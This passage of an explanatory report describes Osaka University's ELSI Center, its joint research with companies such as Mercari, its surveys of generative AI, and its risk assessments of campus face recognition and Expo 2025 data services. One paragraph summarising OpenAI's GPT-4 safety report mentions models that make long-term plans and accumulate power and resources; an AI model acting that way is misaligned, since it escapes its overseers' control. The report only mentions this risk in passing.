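The centre makes publication a condition of its joint research, and the researchers published a good deal from the Mercari project. The ELSI Center (2020) announced at the outset that it would release the products of the research for other companies to use. ELSI NOTE 12 prints the old and new guidelines side by side, and ELSI NOTE 40 includes the application form, which is marked "Strictly Confidential". A journal article by Shikano, Higo and colleagues (2022), *Practical Research on ELSI and RRI*, gives an academic account of the project.

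The rule is less clear for work other than joint research. Kishimoto contrasted the ELSI Center's projects with commissioned research when he spoke to Inui, but the centre's annual report lists its long-running project with Dentsu as commissioned.

Dentsu also took part in the centre's work with Osaka Metro, the city's subway operator. Their study group met ten times between June and November 2020 to discuss the use of personal data. Osaka Metro then adopted five principles, which Kishimoto reproduces in his overview slides for Osaka University. The company promises to obey the law and respect human rights, value customers' wishes, manage data safely, be transparent, and keep reviewing its practice. It also revised its privacy policy and trained staff. The principles are sensible but very general, and they do not rule out any specific use of data.

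A scandal led to the centre's review of the privacy centre at Recruit, a large recruitment and advertising company. In 2019 it emerged that Recruit's job site Rikunabi had sold employers predictions of which students would turn down a job offer. Heechul Ju, the Dentsu researcher interviewed with Kishimoto in 2020, dates the review to 2020–2022 and connects it with Recruit's plan to merge its user accounts after the scandal. Neither he nor Kishimoto gives the review's findings in their slides. Recruit also publishes the magazine that carried Inui's interview.

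By March 2025 the centre had carried out ten projects with nine companies. They were Dentsu, Mercari, the electronics company NEC, the research laboratories of the broadcaster NHK, Ricoh, PwC Consulting (two projects), the 3D data company Kumonos, Mitsubishi Electric and NTT. The centre expected the Dentsu and Ricoh projects and PwC's quantum technology project to continue after April. It has also worked on the practices of Osaka Metro and Recruit, which are not among the nine.

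The Mercari project grew into a joint institute, which opened inside the ELSI Center on 1 July 2025. Mercari's *Leveraging Humanities and Social Sciences Perspectives to Contribute to Creating a World* (2025) gives its English name as the Mercari R4D Research Alliance Laboratory. Osaka University already had 24 joint institutes with companies, but this was its first in the humanities and social sciences. The institute's researchers use Mercari as a fieldwork site and plan to study the ethics of online marketplaces, among other subjects. They plan to share their findings with society as academic results, according to the ELSI Center's *大阪大学 ELSIセンターに「メルカリ R4Dラボ・大阪大学協働研究所」を設立* (2025).

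### Can the centre judge its partners?

A researcher who depends on a company for access, and perhaps for a salary, has good reason not to offend it. The ELSI Center has close ties to companies. An NEC employee worked there on secondment from May 2023 to March 2025, and the centre's *年次報告書 2023* records an agreement with Mercari on shared appointments from August 2023. Mercari's committee also had to approve the plan for the joint research, which included a study of the committee itself.

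Close contact also has advantages. The centre's researchers could not have seen that members ignored the new guidelines if Mercari had not let them sit in, and the company allowed them to publish the finding. So the partnership can produce criticism of a procedure, though criticism of a product that earns money would be a harder test.

In ELSI VOICE, a series of interviews, an R4D manager recalls that Mercari's committee was meant to decide whether the company should go ahead with a project, considering compliance and the company's reputation as well as research ethics. But protecting a company's reputation doesn't always protect the public, because some harms never become a scandal.

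Inoue and colleagues do not report any project that the committee stopped or any product that it changed. Confidentiality may explain part of this, and a good review may improve a plan early enough that nobody has to reject it. But after several years of reviewing every R4D project, Mercari could, without revealing secrets, publish how many it approved, sent back or refused. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee is effective or a formality. Ryuma Shineha, who worked on the Mercari project, has warned that organisations can use RRI as an alibi for a direction they have already chosen.

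### Should ELSI research be compulsory?

Kishimoto's approach is voluntary, because companies come to the centre when they want help. The November 2026 essay in Web Akashi proposes a stricter rule, under which certain science and technology projects could go ahead only if a parallel project studied their non-technical issues. This could eventually become a legal duty, although, according to the essay, such a law would need a separate justification.

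Lawmakers would then have to answer the essay's questions about coverage, independence and whether the findings can change or stop a project. For coverage, the essay suggests considering a project's effect on basic rights, how uncertain the outcome is and whether the damage could be undone. They would also need to decide on the budget and outside evaluation, and say which issues the researchers must examine.

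Voluntary ethics review does not guarantee independence or binding force. Each company decides who sits on its committee and what happens after a bad review, and a company that expects criticism can opt out. But Kishimoto's approach lets people test methods before they become law. This matters because Mercari's experience suggests that committees do not yet know how to assess long-term effects, so a law requiring them to do so now might produce a lot of paperwork.

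Evidence from medicine supports both sides. Fujimoto and colleagues recount that medical ethics committees in Japan began as voluntary bodies in the 1980s and became formal bodies that checked whether studies complied after the government issued guidelines in the late 1990s. Compulsion spread the practice, but the committees' quality still varied, as a member of a health ministry panel complained in 2014.

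Ethics review spread in medicine partly through goodwill, but also because journals and conferences began early on to require a committee's approval, so researchers who wanted to publish had to get it. A company that releases a product without writing a paper doesn't face this requirement. Funders and public bodies that buy technology could set a similar condition for high-risk projects, which would reach some of the companies that never contact the ELSI Center.

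## ELSI NOTEs and risk assessment of AI and data systems

The ELSI Center publishes its surveys, methods and case records as ELSI NOTEs, free reports on current ELSI research and practice in Japan and abroad. Sixteen came out in the year to March 2025, according to the centre's annual report. No. 70 is dated 29 May 2026, so the centre has produced nearly one a month since it opened. Its researchers write many of them, some with company staff or doctoral students. The subjects include quantum technology, insect feed for farm animals, blockchain and fashion, but AI and personal data come up most often in recent NOTEs.

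An ELSI NOTE can appear within days of an event. On 25 May 2026 police arrested a professional baseball manager on suspicion of assaulting his 18-year-old daughter. According to press reports, she had asked ChatGPT for advice, it had referred her to a child guidance centre, and the centre had called the police without asking what she wanted. Four days after the arrest, Fumiko Kudo (2026), a researcher at the ELSI Center, analysed the case in No. 70, *AI相談・通報・事件報道をめぐる論点整理*. She argues against putting longer warnings in a chatbot's first answer, because they could frighten victims away from seeking help, and suggests explaining the possible consequences in stages. Kudo notes that the facts were still unconfirmed, which is a drawback of publishing while a case is still being debated.

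### Two early surveys of generative AI

The most widely read NOTE for which figures are available is No. 26, *生成AI（Generative AI）の倫理的・法的・社会的課題（ELSI）論点の概観*, an overview of the ELSI of generative AI. Katirai, Ide and Kishimoto (2023) published it in April 2023, less than a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, and warned readers that the situation might look quite different a week later.

For image generators, the survey covers training data, copyright, bias, privacy and security, the information environment, the natural environment, and the risks of advanced AI. The part on text generators also covers data, copyright and bias, and another chapter describes reactions in seven fields, including schools and the courts. Katirai and colleagues start from three older questions about AI: whether developers collected the data properly, whether the algorithm is accurate and fair, and whether people use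 the output properly. Generative AI adds another problem, because these models leave out whatever nobody has digitised. Image generators therefore produce Western art by default, and adding other art to the data helps little while Western images dominate the internet.

Much of the survey is about where the data came from. In one analysis of 12 million images used to train Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, nearly half came from 100 web domains. The training data also contained medical photographs. For text models, Katirai and colleagues cite a *TIME* investigation which found that OpenAI had outsourced the labelling of harmful text to Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour.

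Katirai and colleagues mention loss of control in a summary of OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4. The summary lists 12 risks, including the spread of weapons, a race between developers that lowers safety standards, and models that make long-term plans and accumulate power and resources. They give each risk a few lines and repeat OpenAI's account without asking how likely these outcomes are. In the part on image generators, the heading "risks arising from advanced AI systems" covers artists' livelihoods and whether machines could have an aesthetics of their own.

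In No. 30, *Overview of Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues (ELSI) in Generative AI*, published in September 2023, Kishimoto, Katirai and Ide (2023) turned to government policy around the world between April and August of that year. At 67 pages, it is almost twice as long as No. 26. By February 2026, Osaka University's online archive had recorded about 3,800 views of the No. 30 file, compared with about 14,000 of the No. 26 file. The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, a think tank, listed No. 26 first among its sources in a slide presentation on the issues.

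Both surveys are now useful mainly as a record of what people worried about in 2023. No. 26, for instance, reports that nobody seemed to have sued the makers of large language models over copyright yet.

The centre's later work has focused on particular uses of AI. The ELSI Center's news list for August 2025 to February 2026 includes NOTEs on AI in university admissions, people's values regarding AI in healthcare, and media coverage of AI that assesses child abuse cases. Kishimoto and Kudo, who wrote the last of these, concluded that the coverage made AI a scapegoat and drew attention away from the people who had made the decisions. Kishimoto is also an author of No. 63, a guide to using personal data in the AI era. No title in the list suggests work on loss of control or catastrophic risk. This makes sense for a centre that helps organisations decide about specific systems, but its methods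 have little to offer on dangers that come from AI development as a whole.

### Pupils as users

Education is one of the uses of AI that the centre has followed most closely. Wakabayashi and Kishimoto (2025) collected Japanese and foreign examples of generative AI in education in *生成AIの教育への導入のELSI（倫理的・法的・社会的課題）を考えるための国内外ケース集*, NOTE 57. Kishimoto (2025) also published a journal article, *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Education*.

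He points out that earlier AI systems in schools analysed pupils, for example by processing their learning records, whereas generative AI makes pupils active users, which widens both the risks and the benefits. When a school analyses test results, it decides what data goes in and what happens to the output, but pupils using a chatbot decide what to ask, what personal details to type and whether to believe the answer. The effects are therefore much harder for the school to predict.

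Kishimoto proposes that public buyers use procurement guidelines and a system of pledges to influence AI companies, that schools write their own policies, and that teachers and pupils get training. Procurement is probably the strongest of these measures because a company that wants a contract has to accept its terms, but it doesn't cover the free chatbots that pupils use at home.

### Why Kishimoto prefers risk assessment to checklists

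Kishimoto's main practical tool is risk assessment. In his talk on bringing RRI into business, he contrasts it with the "tick box" approach, where a company answers yes or no to criteria that somebody else wrote. The tick-box approach is attractive because it seems to relieve the company of responsibility, since the company can show that it ticked every box if something goes wrong. With a risk assessment, the company itself has to show that its product is acceptable.

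He gave Dentsu-ho, Dentsu's online magazine, two further reasons for assessing risk. Many problems lie in a grey zone between 0 and 1, and an assessment can show how good or bad something is. Assessing risk also makes people ask what they want to protect.

The approach comes from product safety, where an international guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A safe product can therefore still carry some risk, and somebody has to decide how much is tolerable. The equivalent for personal data is a privacy impact assessment. Western governments introduced these assessments for public bodies that handled citizens' data, and the EU now also requires a version of them for high-risk processing by companies.

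The contrast is less sharp in practice. American and Australian privacy assessments check a project against a list of principles, while British and New Zealand ones plot each risk by impact and likelihood. Checklists also let an outsider verify the answers and compare companies, whereas an organisation that assesses its own risks can give itself low scores.

### Face recognition at Osaka University

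In *大阪大学における全学DX推進施策のリスクアセスメント*, NOTE 43, Kishimoto, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) used Osaka University as a test case, assessing a system that lets students and staff open doors with their faces. The system had been installed at 27 places and was the largest of its kind at any Japanese university. The university wanted to replace handwritten logs and a mixture of keys and cards that people often lost. Use was voluntary, and card keys would continue to work.

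The assessors first decided whether an assessment was worth the time and money. They thought it was, because the system was new to the university, used sensitive data and affected many people. They then listed what users might want to protect:

- health and safety
- property
- human rights and privacy
- dignity
- freedom and autonomy
- time and opportunity
- convenience
- personal relationships

The flow of data came next. A user uploads a photograph, which the university keeps on its own server and in a cloud service run by NEC, the system's supplier. Software compares the camera image with the stored photograph and opens the door if they match closely enough. The university deletes the camera images after about two weeks and does not plan to use them for anything else.

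Besides students and staff, the list of people affected included children at the campus nursery, canteen workers, contractors, neighbours, applicants sitting entrance exams and hospital patients.

Each assessor then wrote down possible risks, starting from ten questions the centre had developed with NEC. This produced 57 risks, which the group merged into 13. They were excessive data collection, poor consultation, poor explanation, unclear rules on giving data to public authorities, difficulty of use, weak accountability, recognition errors, exclusion of some users, impersonation, pranks, lack of later checks, bystanders appearing in images and invalid consent. Poor explanation accounted for 21 of the 57, including fears that the university was watching people.

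For each risk, the group scored the impact *I* and the likelihood *L* from 1 to 4 and multiplied them:

*R* = *I* × *L*

A score of 8 or more meant the university had to act, 3 to 6 that it should act as far as possible, and 1 or 2 that action was optional. For mental distress, an impact of 1 meant slight discomfort and 4 meant damage from which a person could not recover. Likelihood depended on the share of people affected, from 1 for under 1% to 4 for at least 50%.

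Before countermeasures, four of the 13 risks fell in the top band, eight in the middle and one at the bottom. The group then proposed countermeasures and rescored the risks as if the university had adopted all 12 countermeasures. No risk then scored above 6.

| Risk | What could go wrong | Share of the 57 | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor consultation | People resent a system that nobody explained or asked them about | 1 | Briefings, a website, talks with those affected, a contact point |
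| Invalid consent | Staff feel pressure to register because their workplace promotes the system | 1 | Briefings, a ban on using registration rates as departmental targets |
| Recognition errors | A student is locked out of a class, or the door opens for a stranger | 8 | Notices at the cameras, card keys as a backup |

The risks of poor consultation and invalid consent were both high before the countermeasures and fell sharply afterwards, mainly because of the briefings. Each was mentioned only once among the 57 risks, so the number of mentions was a poor guide to importance. This supports Kishimoto's advice to include people from different backgrounds, since a smaller group might have missed the pressure on staff.

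A weakness of the arithmetic is that it can give a rare, severe harm the same score as a common, slight one. Suppose 20,000 people use the system. If 150 of them suffer irreversible damage, the score is 4 × 1 = 4. If more than half feel slight discomfort, the score is 1 × 4 = 4. The university is not obliged to act in either case. A rule requiring action on the most severe harms, however rare, would solve this.

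The assessors say that their scores assumed people could keep using card keys, but they then count the cards as a countermeasure that reduces the risk from recognition errors. If the first scores already included this safeguard, the assessors counted it twice.

The group concluded that the remaining risk was broadly acceptable for the university. They acknowledged that this judgement was limited by what they could imagine, and called a follow-up assessment essential. The centre's annual report for that year does not mention one, although it describes regular talks with the office that runs the system.

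### How early and how independent was the assessment?

The centre assessed the system before its release, as Kishimoto recommends, but started late. In slides from March 2025, Kishimoto says the centre first learned of the system from a press release in December 2023. The press release already named NEC as the supplier and April 2024 as the starting date. About ten people carried out the assessment between January and March 2024, and the trial began in June.

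By then the assessors could still make useful changes to the notices, how long the university kept its logs, the registration procedure and the pressure on staff. But the first of the centre's own ten questions is whether face recognition is necessary at all, and that is hard to ask seriously after an organisation has chosen a supplier. None of the 12 countermeasures was a different technology, such as one card for every building. The top band was labelled "avoid", which in risk management usually means giving up the activity, but here it meant that countermeasures were compulsory.

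The centre was late because no procedure required anyone to tell it. Kishimoto stresses that teaching and administration fall outside research ethics review. A researcher who wanted to photograph students' faces for a study would normally need a committee's approval, but the university could install cameras for its own use without that approval. In his slides for the ELSI University Summit, also from March 2025, he asks whether Osaka University and others are introducing AI into teaching and administration without anyone noticing. As a result of the case, the centre now meets the university's digital office every two weeks. It also looked for risks in the digital student card before the card's launch in January 2025.

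Kishimoto and colleagues describe the centre as a third party. This is generous, since the centre belongs to the university that was introducing the system and had developed the assessment method with the company supplying the system. A note on the first page discloses that one author, Takanori Tanaka, was on secondment from NEC. According to the note, he took part as a member of the centre and had no direct connection with the NEC department that provided the technology. The disclosure is clear, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

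The centre's members also set all the scores themselves, in discussion. They interviewed the digital office, but only imagined the students, cleaners and patients in the assessment. They left out cybersecurity because the university was handling it separately, although a leak of face data could be among the worst outcomes, since people can't change their faces the way they can change a password. They also left out possible later uses, such as taking attendance in class, and said that these would need their own assessment.

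### Value and privacy at Expo 2025

Kishimoto helped design a different kind of assessment for the world exposition in Osaka, which ran from April to October 2025. He describes it in *大阪・関西万博における責任あるデータ利活用の試みとしての"VPIA"*, NOTE 65 (Kishimoto, 2025). The Expo's organisers wanted to share visitors' data between services, including an AI route planner and payment by face recognition. Kishimoto joined their expert panel on data in March 2022.

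The panel's main concern was consent. In slides from January 2026, Kishimoto complains that privacy policies shift responsibility for safe data use to users. People can't tell what agreeing will lead to, especially when AI is involved, and often can't get the service otherwise. An ordinary privacy impact assessment would not solve this, because a thorough one is as long and difficult as the policy. Such an assessment also leaves out benefits, and Kishimoto argues that people accept some risk for a large benefit but have no reason to accept even a small risk without any benefit.

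The organisers first proposed the name "Value Impact Assessment". Some members of the panel objected that this would seem to hide the risks, so it became the Value and Privacy Impact Assessment (VPIA). It worked as follows:

1. The company providing a service checked whether it needed an assessment. One tick on a checklist adapted from London's transport authority was enough to require a full one.
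2. The company described the service's value to individuals and society, mapped the data flow, assessed the risks, chose countermeasures and estimated the residual risk. It also confirmed that it had obeyed the law and consulted the necessary people.
3. The organisers checked that the report was complete.
4. Five outside reviewers, chosen to represent users, ELSI, young people, international views and data sharing, each answered six questions about it.
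5. The organisers published a summary and each reviewer's answers, with a link from the screen where visitors gave consent.

The reviewers said whether they could understand the company's account of a service's value, data handling and risks "fully", "mostly" or only in part. They did not judge whether the service was acceptable. Kishimoto defends this on the grounds that they represented ordinary users and were not there to endorse the service. But a company could still get top marks by clearly explaining a bad service. A visitor in a hurry could read the view of a reviewer similar to them, an idea that came partly from a 2022 workshop with 13 Osaka students.

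Of the 32 systems that shared data, 13 passed on information about individuals. These 13 systems made up ten services, eight of which had a full assessment and two a partial one. Visitors gave consent about 2.8 million times, and Kishimoto reports no notable incidents. This six-month record is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence of the assessment's effect, because there was no similar event without an assessment for comparison. He gives no figures on how many visitors opened the reports or refused consent after reading them.

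More than 1,000 comments arrived in the first month. Many readers found the explanations clear, and some valued the opinions of people close to their own age. Others complained that the text was too long to read, even though the system was meant to solve that problem.

Value was hard to assess in advance. The organisers used entry data to plan evening events, a benefit nobody had foreseen. The rewards programme became less valuable to each member as more people joined, and staff struggled with the face payment system. The VPIA also did not combine value and risk in a single judgement. The panel had considered scoring each service's contribution to the UN's development goals but dropped the idea as too complicated, so visitors had to weigh value against risk themselves.

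Even so, asking about value would have improved the university's assessment, where the benefits of face recognition received little attention. Unlike the university, the Expo also brought in outsiders, but they judged only whether the reports were understandable. At the university, insiders judged whether the risk was acceptable, so neither case shows what happens when outsiders decide that a risk is too high.

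Kishimoto is not a neutral observer of the Expo. In NOTE 64, which covers the event as a whole, he discloses that he helped create the assessment and visited the Expo 42 times as a fan. The organisers' staff also checked the facts in NOTE 65, which still records plenty of criticism, including doubts about whether some low-risk services needed an assessment at all. NOTE 65's suggestions for next time include illustrated or video summaries, lighter checks for simple uses of data, and regular reassessment, which one discussion put at about every two months.
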